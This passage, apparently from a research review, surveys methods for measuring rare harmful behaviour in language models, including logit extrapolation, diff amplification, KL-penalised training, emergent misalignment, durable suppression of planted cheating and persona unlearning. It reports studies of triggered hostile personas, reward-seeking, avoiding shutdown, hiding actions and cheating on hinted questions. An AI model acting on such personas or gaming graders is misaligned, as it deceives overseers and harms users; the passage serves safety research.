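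For a single choice between two tokens, the line follows from the formula. The log odds of one token against another is the difference between their logits, and blending makes this difference change linearly with α. Suppose the first token decides whether the model complies, and the odds of complying are even in the variant and one in a million in the target. The blended model's odds are about one in 32 at α = 0.25 and one in 1,000 at α = 0.5. When a probability is small, its logarithm is almost the same as the log odds, so the log of the compliance rate is also nearly linear in α. The two differ when the probability is close to one, which is why the line fails there.

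A full reply involves many tokens and can be harmful in many ways, so for full replies the straight line is an empirical finding. If each kind of harmful reply followed its own line, with its own slope, the total would follow a curve that flattens as α approaches 1, because the steepest lines dominate near the variant and the flattest near the target. A line fitted near the variant would therefore underestimate the target's rate. In the extreme case, the variant doesn't make some kind of harm more common at all, and the method misses that harm, as importance sampling would with a poor proposal.

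The procedure begins at α = 0.95 and moves towards the variant in steps of 0.05, sampling ten replies at each step, until the model complies at least half the time. It then moves back towards the target, sampling more replies per step, up to 100, and stops at the first step where no reply complies. The line uses only the steps on the way back.

The stopping rule can bias the estimate upwards. If the true rate at some step is 0.5%, 100 replies have a 39% chance of including at least one that complies. The fit includes the step only when this happens, and the average measured rate in those cases is about 1.3%, or 2.5 times the true rate. This raises the low end of the line and makes it too flat. Whether the bias outweighs the effect of curvature probably varies by request.

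### Ranking prompts and estimating rates

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on the requests that had produced no compliant answer in the first 100 of their 100,000 direct samples. They used AUROC to measure how well each method's estimates separated requests with at least one compliant answer in all 100,000 samples from requests with none. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

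Logit Path Extrapolation reached the same AUROC as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies. It also did better than importance sampling, but that comparison used the altered model as an untuned proposal. Tuning the proposal, as Angell and colleagues did, might have narrowed the gap. Each blended reply requires running two models, so if they are the same size, 30 times fewer replies means about 15 times less computation.

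AUROC measures only the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. Pernice and Aranguri plot some extrapolated rates next to direct counts, but they don't report how far off the rates were overall. The result therefore supports using the method to decide which prompts to sample more, but it doesn't show that the estimates are close to the true rates.

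The distance of the extrapolation is another reason for caution. With 100 replies per step, the fit can only include rates from 1% to about 50%, a range of less than two orders of magnitude. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 extends the line three orders of magnitude below that range. Errors by the judge also matter, because the judge labels both the 100,000 reference replies and the replies used in the fit. If its false-positive rate were one in 100,000, it would put 63% of the requests that never produce compliance in the wrong group.

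Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to any pass-or-fail test, including tests on multi-turn conversations. The test could be whether a judge recognises a malicious persona in a long passage. For a post-trained model, the less safe variant could be its base model, if the persona is more common there. A base model has no ready-made variant that is less safe, so the researcher would have to make one by steering the model or fine-tuning it on a malicious character's text. In both cases, the researcher would first have to check that the rate of the persona follows a straight line, because the published evidence covers only compliance with harmful requests in one small model.

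### Amplifying what training changed

The same arithmetic can bring a rare behaviour to light without estimating its rate. *Goodfire's Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compares a model before and after a stage of training and exaggerates the difference:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

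Suppose a single token decides whether the model makes some disturbing remark, and training raised the odds of the remark from one in ten million to one in a million. Each unit of α multiplies the odds by another factor of ten, so at α = 4 they are one in 100. A few hundred replies would then probably be enough to find the remark, while direct sampling would take millions.

The method finds only behaviours that training made more likely. If a malicious persona is as probable after training as before, its odds stay the same at every value of α. We also can't infer a behaviour's frequency in the trained model from its frequency in the amplified replies alone. Odds of one in 100 at α = 4 could come from a behaviour with odds of one in a million that training had made ten times more likely, or from one with odds of one in 1,600 that training had made twice as likely.

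## How training data and post-training change the probabilities

If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, a formula gives the change in each reply's probability. Real post-training departs from this formula in several ways, so researchers still need to measure the probabilities before and after training.

### What a KL penalty does to a rare persona

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a reward function scores them, and an optimizer changes the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because otherwise the model may drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard result. Let p₀ be the starting model, r(c, x) the reward for reply x in context c, and β the strength of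 the penalty. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from p₀, and the best possible model is

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_0(x \mid c)\; e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

Each reply's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z(c) makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a hostile persona has a weight of 1% before training, each of its replies gets a reward 1 lower than any other persona's, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies its odds of 1 to 99 by e^(−10), or about 1/22,000, which leaves a weight of about 5 in 10 million. The weight never reaches zero, because the exponential factor is always positive, but it depends heavily on β. At β = 1 the weight would be 0.37%, and at β = 0.05 it would be about 2 in 100 billion.

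However, the reward applies to replies rather than speakers. Suppose half of the hostile persona's replies match a helpful speaker's and earn the same reward. Training then nearly eliminates the bad half and leaves the good half unchanged. The chance of a bad reply falls from 0.5% to about 2 in 10 million, but the persona's weight falls only from 1% to 0.5%. Nardo's hostile characters that behave well until triggered are the extreme case, because they earn full reward on every training prompt and lose no weight.

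### Where real training departs from the formula

Some training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 3 is one example. Without the penalty, the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring replies. How close the real model gets to this depends partly on when the developers stop training.

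Training can also stop well short of the optimum, and errors in a rare persona's weight barely affect the reward. In the first example, a model that left the persona at one in 100,000 would give it about 20 times too much weight but lose only about two millionths of a unit of reward. The model also learns only from replies it writes during training. If it writes a million replies, a persona with a weight of one in ten million has about a 10% chance of appearing at all.

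The formula applies to each context separately, so it can't predict the persona's weight for a prompt that never appears in training. Its weight in a villain's scene depends on how the network generalises if the training prompts are all maths problems and polite requests.

The reward may also favour properties the developers did not want, because any property that tends to accompany preferred replies becomes more likely. Bhalla and colleagues found that preference training on Dolci, an open dataset, left a model easier to jailbreak than it had been after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers often build a reward model, a network that scores replies in place of people, from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that the inherited biases are surprisingly durable, even when the source and amount of preference data change. Pretraining can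 therefore affect both p₀ and r.

Two common methods, SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), don't sample replies from the model. SFT trains on example replies with the same loss as pretraining. DPO trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. In theory, DPO has the optimum given by the formula, but it can only train directly against a rare persona if the pairs include something that persona would write.

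### A coin flip before and after post-training

Marks and colleagues tested whether post-training changes only what the Assistant says. They wrote a user message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to predict the user's next word. In one version, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. They tried 50 versions, combining five harmless tasks with five harmful ones and swapping which task was assigned to heads. The base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

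*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen's follow-up, found the same contrast in open models. Within each family, larger post-trained models generally preferred the harmless outcome more strongly. Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 83%, and Llama 3.1 8B only about 54%. One small Gemma model slightly preferred the harmful outcome, which Nguyen could not explain.

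Nguyen then traced the preference through the released checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and 3.1 models. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems such as maths questions. In the Instruct models, the preference was still absent after SFT and rose sharply at DPO, while in the Think models it never appeared.

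The likely reason is the preference data. The pairs for Instruct compare chat replies, while those for Think compare a strong reasoner's output with a weak one's. This fits the formula, since a reward that doesn't depend on whether a task is harmful shouldn't change the model's preference between tasks.

Learning about users from safety data doesn't easily explain the result, because that data contains many harmful requests and should make a model expect the harmful outcome more often. Nguyen suggests instead that the Assistant's traits may spread to other speakers, or that post-training may change the predictor as a whole, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, we can't assume that a post-trained model's predictions for other speakers match the base model's. The coin flip measures a choice between two common words, so it provides no direct evidence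 about rare personas.

### Changing what the base model learns about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the starting distribution by training four base models from scratch on text that varied in how it described AI systems. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

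The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in only 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
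|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had as strong an effect on questions they didn't cover as on those they did, so they did more than teach particular answers. The documents about misaligned AI had only a small effect on the questions they covered, and none on the others.

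The researchers then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra documents about aligned AI. Post-training and the system prompt together cut the unfiltered model's odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about 1.6, while the documents alone cut them by a factor of about eight. The comparison is not quite fair, because the safety data in post-training dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity rather than deception or power-seeking.

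The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI had the highest misalignment rate before post-training, but a lower rate than the unfiltered model afterwards. A developer who ranked the base models by misalignment would therefore have put the post-trained models in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

Adding documents about aligned AI during the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as spreading about ten times as many throughout. The misalignment rates after post-training were 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively. The researchers used no reinforcement learning and trained only one model per condition. All the rates are far too high to show what happens to a persona with a weight of one in a million.

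### Building a persona in from the start

Minder and colleagues wrote the desired persona into the pretraining text. They selected about 10% of the documents in a web corpus, half of them (by token count) harmful and half harmless. A separate language model then added a short first-person comment to each, judging the preceding passage against a written constitution. The comments made up about 0.55% of the training text. The researchers trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, adding the comments from the start, only near the end, at both points, or not at all. They then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning.

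Models trained with the comments from the start followed the constitution better and chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Late comments did not reduce risky choices. The advantage of early comments over late ones on these dilemmas was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens and about 19 points in the larger one. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks.

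The improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning replies were written in the same persona. The researchers call this persona binding because it attaches the pretraining persona to the Assistant. To check where the values came from, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, while a model without comments never cited them.

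After further training on chemistry text, the early-comment models still showed better values than the others, but all the models became much easier to jailbreak. Minder and colleagues leave open whether persona binding would persist through reinforcement learning.

The method adds a persona without removing the others. The models still learned to predict the harmful documents, so a malicious persona could keep most of its probability in contexts that don't elicit the Assistant.

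### How values shift from stage to stage

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked how Llama and Qwen models' replies to 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion changed during post-training. GPT-4o judged whether each of five replies per question supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the subject. Most of the change came early in SFT. Training a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised its probability of a neutral reply on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the probability was already close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on a set of synthetic instructions instead hardly changed neutrality but raised support by 15 points.

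Preference training usually changed the models' positions less. In standard datasets, the preferred and rejected replies often express nearly the same values, so values have little influence on the reward. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from standard data as minimal, but one method increased supportive replies on climate change by 27 points. When they made pairs that differed in values, preference training could change the model's positions.

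A fine-tuned model can also express a minority's views less often than they appear in its training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey answers from pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, varying the mix in steps of ten percentage points. On questions the training covered, the models favoured the majority more than the data did. The full answer distributions showed the same pattern, so the effect did not come only from always picking the most likely answer. The effect was smaller when the models reasoned before answering.

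The order and choice of methods also determined whether later training could undo a preference. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix could always undo it. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to correct an extreme preference. Some sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mix.

If the same thing happened to a hostile speaker who wrote one in 10,000 training examples, that speaker's weight in the model would be less than one in 10,000. But the smallest minority in the experiment was 10%, so the result may not hold for a speaker this rare.

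### A narrower distribution is not always a safer one

Post-trained models usually give less varied replies than base models, which may make harmful replies seem to have disappeared. The table gives hypothetical persona weights for a base model and for two possible results of post-training.

| Persona | Base model | Narrower model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient expert | 40% | 97% | 40% |
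| Casual forum poster | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| Blunt critic | 20% | 0.9% | 20% |
| Joker | 9.99% | 0.076% | About 10% |
| Malicious adviser | 0.01% | 0.024% | 0.00001% |
| Chance that two replies share a persona | 30% | 94% | 30% |

The narrower model has lost nearly all its variety, but its malicious adviser is more than twice as common as before. The KL formula can produce this result if the forum poster, the critic and the joker receive less reward than the expert, and the malicious adviser writes the same replies as the expert on every training prompt. The first three then lose weight, and the expert and the malicious adviser gain it in proportion, because the ratio between their weights stays the same.

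Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in OLMo 3 7B by drawing 16 replies to each prompt and calculating how much they differed in meaning. Across 15 tasks, the Think line ended with 38% of the base model's diversity and the Instruct line with 34%. Think lost most of it during SFT, which used examples from just two teacher models, while Instruct lost a large share during DPO. A version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%.

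On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its diversity. Its replies still often contradicted one another, so its opinions may have stayed more varied than the replies' similarity in meaning suggests. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions were real disagreement or incoherence. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which together held up to 5% of the probability at each step. These settings would have hidden many rare replies even if the model could produce them.

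*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested the 7B Think model on 76 scenarios about behaviours such as avoiding shutdown and hiding unwanted actions. A judge model scored one greedily decoded reply to each scenario. The next table shows these results beside the diversity measurements.

| Stage of OLMo 3 7B Think | Diversity compared with the base model | Replies showing these behaviours |
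|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 38% | 25% |
| After DPO | 34% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 12% |

Diversity hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning, but the rate of these behaviours rose by half and then fell by two thirds. The rate reached 46% early in reinforcement learning. A tester who used diversity as a measure of safety would have missed these changes.

The exact rates are uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of verdicts overall, and on 55% at the peak. The average score also fell less than the rate, from 0.30 after SFT to 0.22 at the end. But Alparslan and colleagues found a similar decline in a 32-billion-parameter version, from 36% after SFT to 22% in the final model. They did not test the base model, so the results don't show whether post-training as a whole made these behaviours rarer.

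### Whether heavy reinforcement learning leaves personas behind

Measuring personas in a base model helps predict a post-trained model's behaviour only if the personas survive post-training in some recognisable form. Critics of the persona view doubt that they will survive much heavier reinforcement learning.

One objection is that further training may move a model far from the characters it learned earlier. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* notes that reinforcement learning can now use as much computation as pretraining, on very different data, so the character selected in earlier stages may drift unpredictably. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that pretraining text contains no real superintelligent AI. A model that became superintelligent through training would have to extrapolate beyond any character in that text, and its values might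 not develop as a human's would.

Critics also point to changes in how models reason. *how does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that if training only chose among existing characters, the model's written reasoning should stay broadly human-like. But under strong pressure, that reasoning can become harder to read and less faithful to how the model reaches its answer. In *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), models trained with verifiable rewards were much less sensitive to the persona named in the prompt than models trained in other ways. The tests included maths problems, where a correct answer earns the same reward whether the prompt asks for an expert or a carpenter, so the results don't show that the personas' values have disappeared.

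Reinforcement learning also appears to teach a tendency that may not come from any persona. OpenAI calls it reward-seeking, which means pursuing what the grader rewards instead of what the designers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. The tendency could still come from a persona, since human writing includes many people who tell examiners what they want to hear.

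In defence of the persona view, Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining already gives a model flexible machinery for simulating people with goals, and that further training will tend to reuse it instead of building something new. They cite an earlier study in which fewer than 1% of the features found in a model's activations were specific to the post-trained version. They add that post-training grew substantially during 2025 without making personas noticeably worse at predicting behaviour, though they accept that this could change. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, also conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. OLMo 3 kept 93% of its diversity when it went through reinforcement learning without the other stages, which also supports this, but that training used only about 105,000 prompts per model, so the result is weak evidence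 about much larger runs.

*RL creates split personas* proposes that a heavily trained model adopts whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in the current context. For example, the same model might cheat on tasks that resemble its training but behave well in ordinary conversation. The post offers no new experiments and describes the idea as far from proven. If the idea is right, personas would still be useful for describing behaviour, but a base model's average persona weights would be a poor guide to which persona appears in a given context.

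Marks and colleagues describe a problem that even a complete list of a model's personas would not reveal. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches to Bob, a search for dishonest personas would find none, because Bob is honest, even though the system as a whole still conceals information it has.

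The KL formula suggests a test of how informative base-model personas are. If a persona's replies earn less reward than other replies by the same amount in every context, training should multiply the persona's odds by the same factor in every context. Suppose a malicious persona has odds of one in 100 on one set of prompts and one in 10,000 on another. If training divides both odds by 1,000, the base-model measurements still show where the risk is highest. If the two factors differ unpredictably, and more so as reinforcement learning continues, the critics are probably right.

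OLMo 3's public checkpoints make it possible to track a malicious persona from the base model through every stage of training, but none of the studies here did so.

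## Testing whether the tail was removed or hidden

Even if we knew exactly how often a malicious persona appeared at each stage of training, we would not know whether training had removed it or only hidden it. Suppose its rate fell from one reply in 100 to one in a million. It might stay that rare after an unusual prompt or another round of training, or it might return as soon as conditions changed.

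### Criteria for removal and hiding

A persona can be considered removed if it stays rare across contexts, after further training, and when researchers change the model's activations directly. It is hidden if it is rare only under default conditions, such as ordinary prompts to the model as released. Removal can't mean a probability of zero, because the optimum of training with a KL penalty leaves every possible reply some probability.

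The table gives invented rates of malicious replies for three models. The control never had the persona.

| Condition | Control | Persona removed | Persona hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| After a page in the persona's voice | 2% | 2% | 60% |
| With moderate steering towards malice | 3% | 3% | 50% |
| After training on 100 malicious replies | 5% | 5% | 70% |
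| After training on unrelated text | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

The three models have the same rate on ordinary prompts, so these prompts cannot distinguish them, however many replies are sampled. The other conditions can, and most of them require only a few dozen replies, which is enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 70%.

The control is necessary because these treatments can produce malice in a model that had none. Fine-tuning on 100 malicious replies might make a model malicious just as quickly if it never had the trait. A long enough passage can also raise a persona from a very low weight, and strong enough steering can force many kinds of behaviour. Easy recovery is therefore evidence of hiding only if the same treatment has less effect on the control.

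When researchers plant a behaviour themselves, the control is the model as it was beforehand. A control is harder to find for a natural persona, because any model trained on web text has been trained on many villains. The model that Tice and colleagues trained without most discussion of AI comes close to a control for hostile AI characters, though its training data still included hostile humans.

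A failed attempt at recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the tester may not have tried the right prompt or training data.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

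*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. After training on wrong car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect in a reasoning model, whose written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

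To find what changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on activations from the base model, then looked for features that became more active after they trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. Of the 2.1 million features, they tested 1,000 by steering and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

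The strongest of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text, so they named it the toxic persona feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it give malicious answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it made them behave better.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment rate to 0%. The paper's figure is 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous reply. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

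This fast reversal shows that the default rate fell, but the persona could still be hidden. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated data had stopped the misbehaviour from spreading but removed less of the insecure coding behind it. *Conditional misalignment* provides more direct evidence of hiding, because its models misbehaved again when test prompts resembled the original training data.

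Wang and colleagues also found that when only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, but the misalignment score on their behavioural test was still 0%. The score became positive at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature may have been tracking a rise in the tail that was too small for the test to detect. Importance sampling on the same models could check this by estimating how much the probability of a malicious answer had risen at 5%.

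### An old persona or a new one

We can use emergent misalignment to find out what post-training left behind if fine-tuning brings out a malicious persona that the model learned in pretraining. We learn much less about the original model if fine-tuning creates the persona instead.

Several results suggest that the persona existed before fine-tuning. The toxic persona feature comes from an autoencoder trained on the base model, and steering can produce malicious answers without any fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. Steering the well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B along a single feature, which responds to attempts to bring out an "evil" assistant, gave a rate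 of 62%.

As a control, which steering studies often omit, they also steered three of the models along 50 features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. The highest misalignment rate each random feature produced while the text stayed coherent averaged 0.2% or less. The average was between 2% and 5% for features chosen because their descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation or similar themes. Steering along just any feature therefore doesn't produce malice, and only a fifth of the chosen features produced it at all.

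As with persona vectors, though, a feature's existence gives no estimate of how often the persona would appear.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning did cause it after a language model rewrote the same content as instructions and replies. One explanation is that a harmful reply in the assistant's turn is stronger evidence about the Assistant than a villain in a story. This would fit what Liu, Wang and colleagues found with bad advice in prompts. The other possibility Vetter and colleagues raise is that phrasing produced by a language model matters in itself.

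In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep personas apart, in addition to any shift of weight towards a malicious one. In the mixture formula, a shift of weight changes p(z | c), the chance of each persona, while this collapse changes p(x | z, c), what each persona would write.

One study had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values in the roles of 100 different people, answering each question ten times in each role. It compared each original model with one version fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned on secure code. For GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 48% after secure code. The models' repeated answers in the same role also became less consistent. On average, the consistency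 score fell by 75% after insecure code and by 60% after secure code.

Most of the loss of consistency therefore came from fine-tuning in general. Scores on a general knowledge test did not detectably drop, which is evidence against a general loss of ability. The internal evidence is fairly weak. In the one model examined, activations for 1,000 roles varied along about 10% fewer effective directions at the final layer after fine-tuning on insecure code, but the average difference from the secure-code version over all 94 layers was only half a percentage point.

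The answers the models gave without a role are a stronger argument for some kind of collapse. Most of the models trained on insecure code rated care and fairness highly, along with nearly everything else, whereas the original models rated both as unimportant when playing a toxic character. If fine-tuning had only replaced the Assistant with a toxic character, the ratings should have looked more like that character's. Costa and Vicente accept that both changes can happen together.

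Even if fine-tuning does bring out an old persona, we can infer almost nothing from this about how common the persona was before. Suppose training followed Bayes' rule and a persona started with odds of one in a million. With 6,000 training examples, it would reach even odds if each example were only 0.23% more likely under that persona than under the others. If it started at one in a billion, 0.35% would be enough.

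### How long suppression lasts

It is easier to test whether a behaviour was removed or hidden when the behaviour was planted, because its origin is known. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a different behaviour in each of two models. One learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The other was trained on insecure code and misbehaved on many kinds of prompts. They then tried to suppress each behaviour and trained the models further to see how much of it returned.

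Their baselines included supervised fine-tuning on good answers and a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt. They also introduced their own method, PEARL. Earlier work had found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that has begun a bad reply tends to continue it. PEARL therefore collects bad replies from the misbehaving model, cuts them off at random points, and rewards the model for continuing well from there, as well as for giving good replies from the start.

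The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B cheated, measured as the share of questions it answered correctly without a hint but incorrectly with one. The rate was 26.1% before the researchers planted the behaviour and 70.3% afterwards.

| Method | Just after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
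| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

For all three methods, the cheating rate about doubled after training on material unrelated to cheating. This looks like hidden behaviour coming back, but the numbers are small. The model answered only a little over half of the 200 test questions correctly without a hint, so the increase for supervised fine-tuning is from about seven questions to twelve in each of three runs. The original model also followed hints fairly often, so the increase may be partly a return to its original behaviour.

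Unrelated training can also have the opposite effect. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the cheating rate was still 75% after reinforcement learning, but training on the reasoning examples then reduced it to 5%.

When the researchers planted the behaviour, 2,000 examples raised the rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. After suppression, another 2,000 raised it to at most about 36% (last column of the table). If the training settings were similar, the suppressed models were slower to learn to cheat than the original model was, whereas easy recovery would have made them faster. But this doesn't prove that the behaviour was removed, because suppression may have added a strong habit of ignoring hints on top of an intact habit of following them.

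The differences between methods were larger for the model trained on insecure code, which initially misbehaved in 29.5% of its replies. For this model, the reinforcement learning and PEARL runs began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | Just after suppression | After 18,000 more examples of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.3% |
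| PEARL | 1.0% | Under 2% |

Unrelated reasoning examples hardly changed these rates. PEARL did even better without the initial fine-tuning, with a misalignment rate of 0.13% just after suppression. But the test had eight prompts with 100 replies each, so 0.13% is about one reply in 800. Even for those eight prompts, one event in 800 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.003% to 0.7%. The study therefore suggests that PEARL can make a common behaviour uncommon, but it can't show what happened to the far tail.

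On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning resisted 2,000 examples of cheating better than PEARL did, probably because its training data dealt directly with the hints.

A method can also reach a low rate by breaking the model. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the bad replies less likely, reduced Qwen3-4B's cheating rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly.

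### Unlearning a persona

*LLM Persona Unlearning* sets the more demanding goal of making a persona hard to bring out even when a user prompts for it. The paper calls a persona inaccessible if its expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays below a chosen tolerance for every prompt used to request it and every question that gives it a chance to appear. The edited model may still retain information about the persona and describe it.

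This definition is strict about prompts but less strict about rare replies. With a tolerance of 0.01, a prompt could still produce the full persona in one reply out of 100. Experiments can also test only a sample of the possible prompts.

Their method, PACE, starts with 400 pairs of answers. Each pair answers the same question, once in the unwanted persona (such as sycophantic) and once in a desirable counterpart (such as honest). PACE uses these pairs to compute a persona vector. It then changes the model's weights so that, when the model is prompted to adopt the persona, the activations just before the answer point less in the vector's direction. It also keeps the rest of the activations close to those for the desirable answer, so that the model still responds sensibly.

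The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. A forgetting score of 100 means a judge model detected no trace of the persona, and 0 means the persona dominated every answer. General ability is the average score on four standard tests, and the original model averaged 68.7. For the last column, another language model rewrote the request up to five times per question, and the researchers kept the answer that showed the persona most strongly.

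| Persona | Forgetting, original model | Forgetting after PACE | General ability after PACE | Forgetting, worst of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100 | 65.8 | 75.5 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100 | 63.8 | 100 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100 | 64.3 | 99.0 |

General ability fell by three to five points here. Across the three smaller models in the study, the drop ranged from zero to nearly six points.

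Repeated attempts partly recovered the sycophantic and hallucinating personas, so PACE had hidden these to some extent. The evil persona scored 91.5 in the same test, which used 50 questions. This could mean that about four questions led to a fully evil answer or that many answers were slightly malicious, and the difference matters for estimating a tail. The suppression mostly lasted through five-turn conversations, and for the impolite persona it held in four other languages.

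These three tests change only the text the model reads. The researchers edit the weights because people who download an open model can switch off filters and other outside controls. They can also train the model further, so a test like He and colleagues' unrelated training would be a natural next step.

Some older unlearning methods got high forgetting scores because their models gave garbled answers. Two of them scored above 73 on the impolite persona in an early comparison, but only 19 of 250 answers from one model and three of 250 from the other were coherent enough for the judge to assess. A forgetting score therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of answer quality, which the study provides.

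### What remains in the activations

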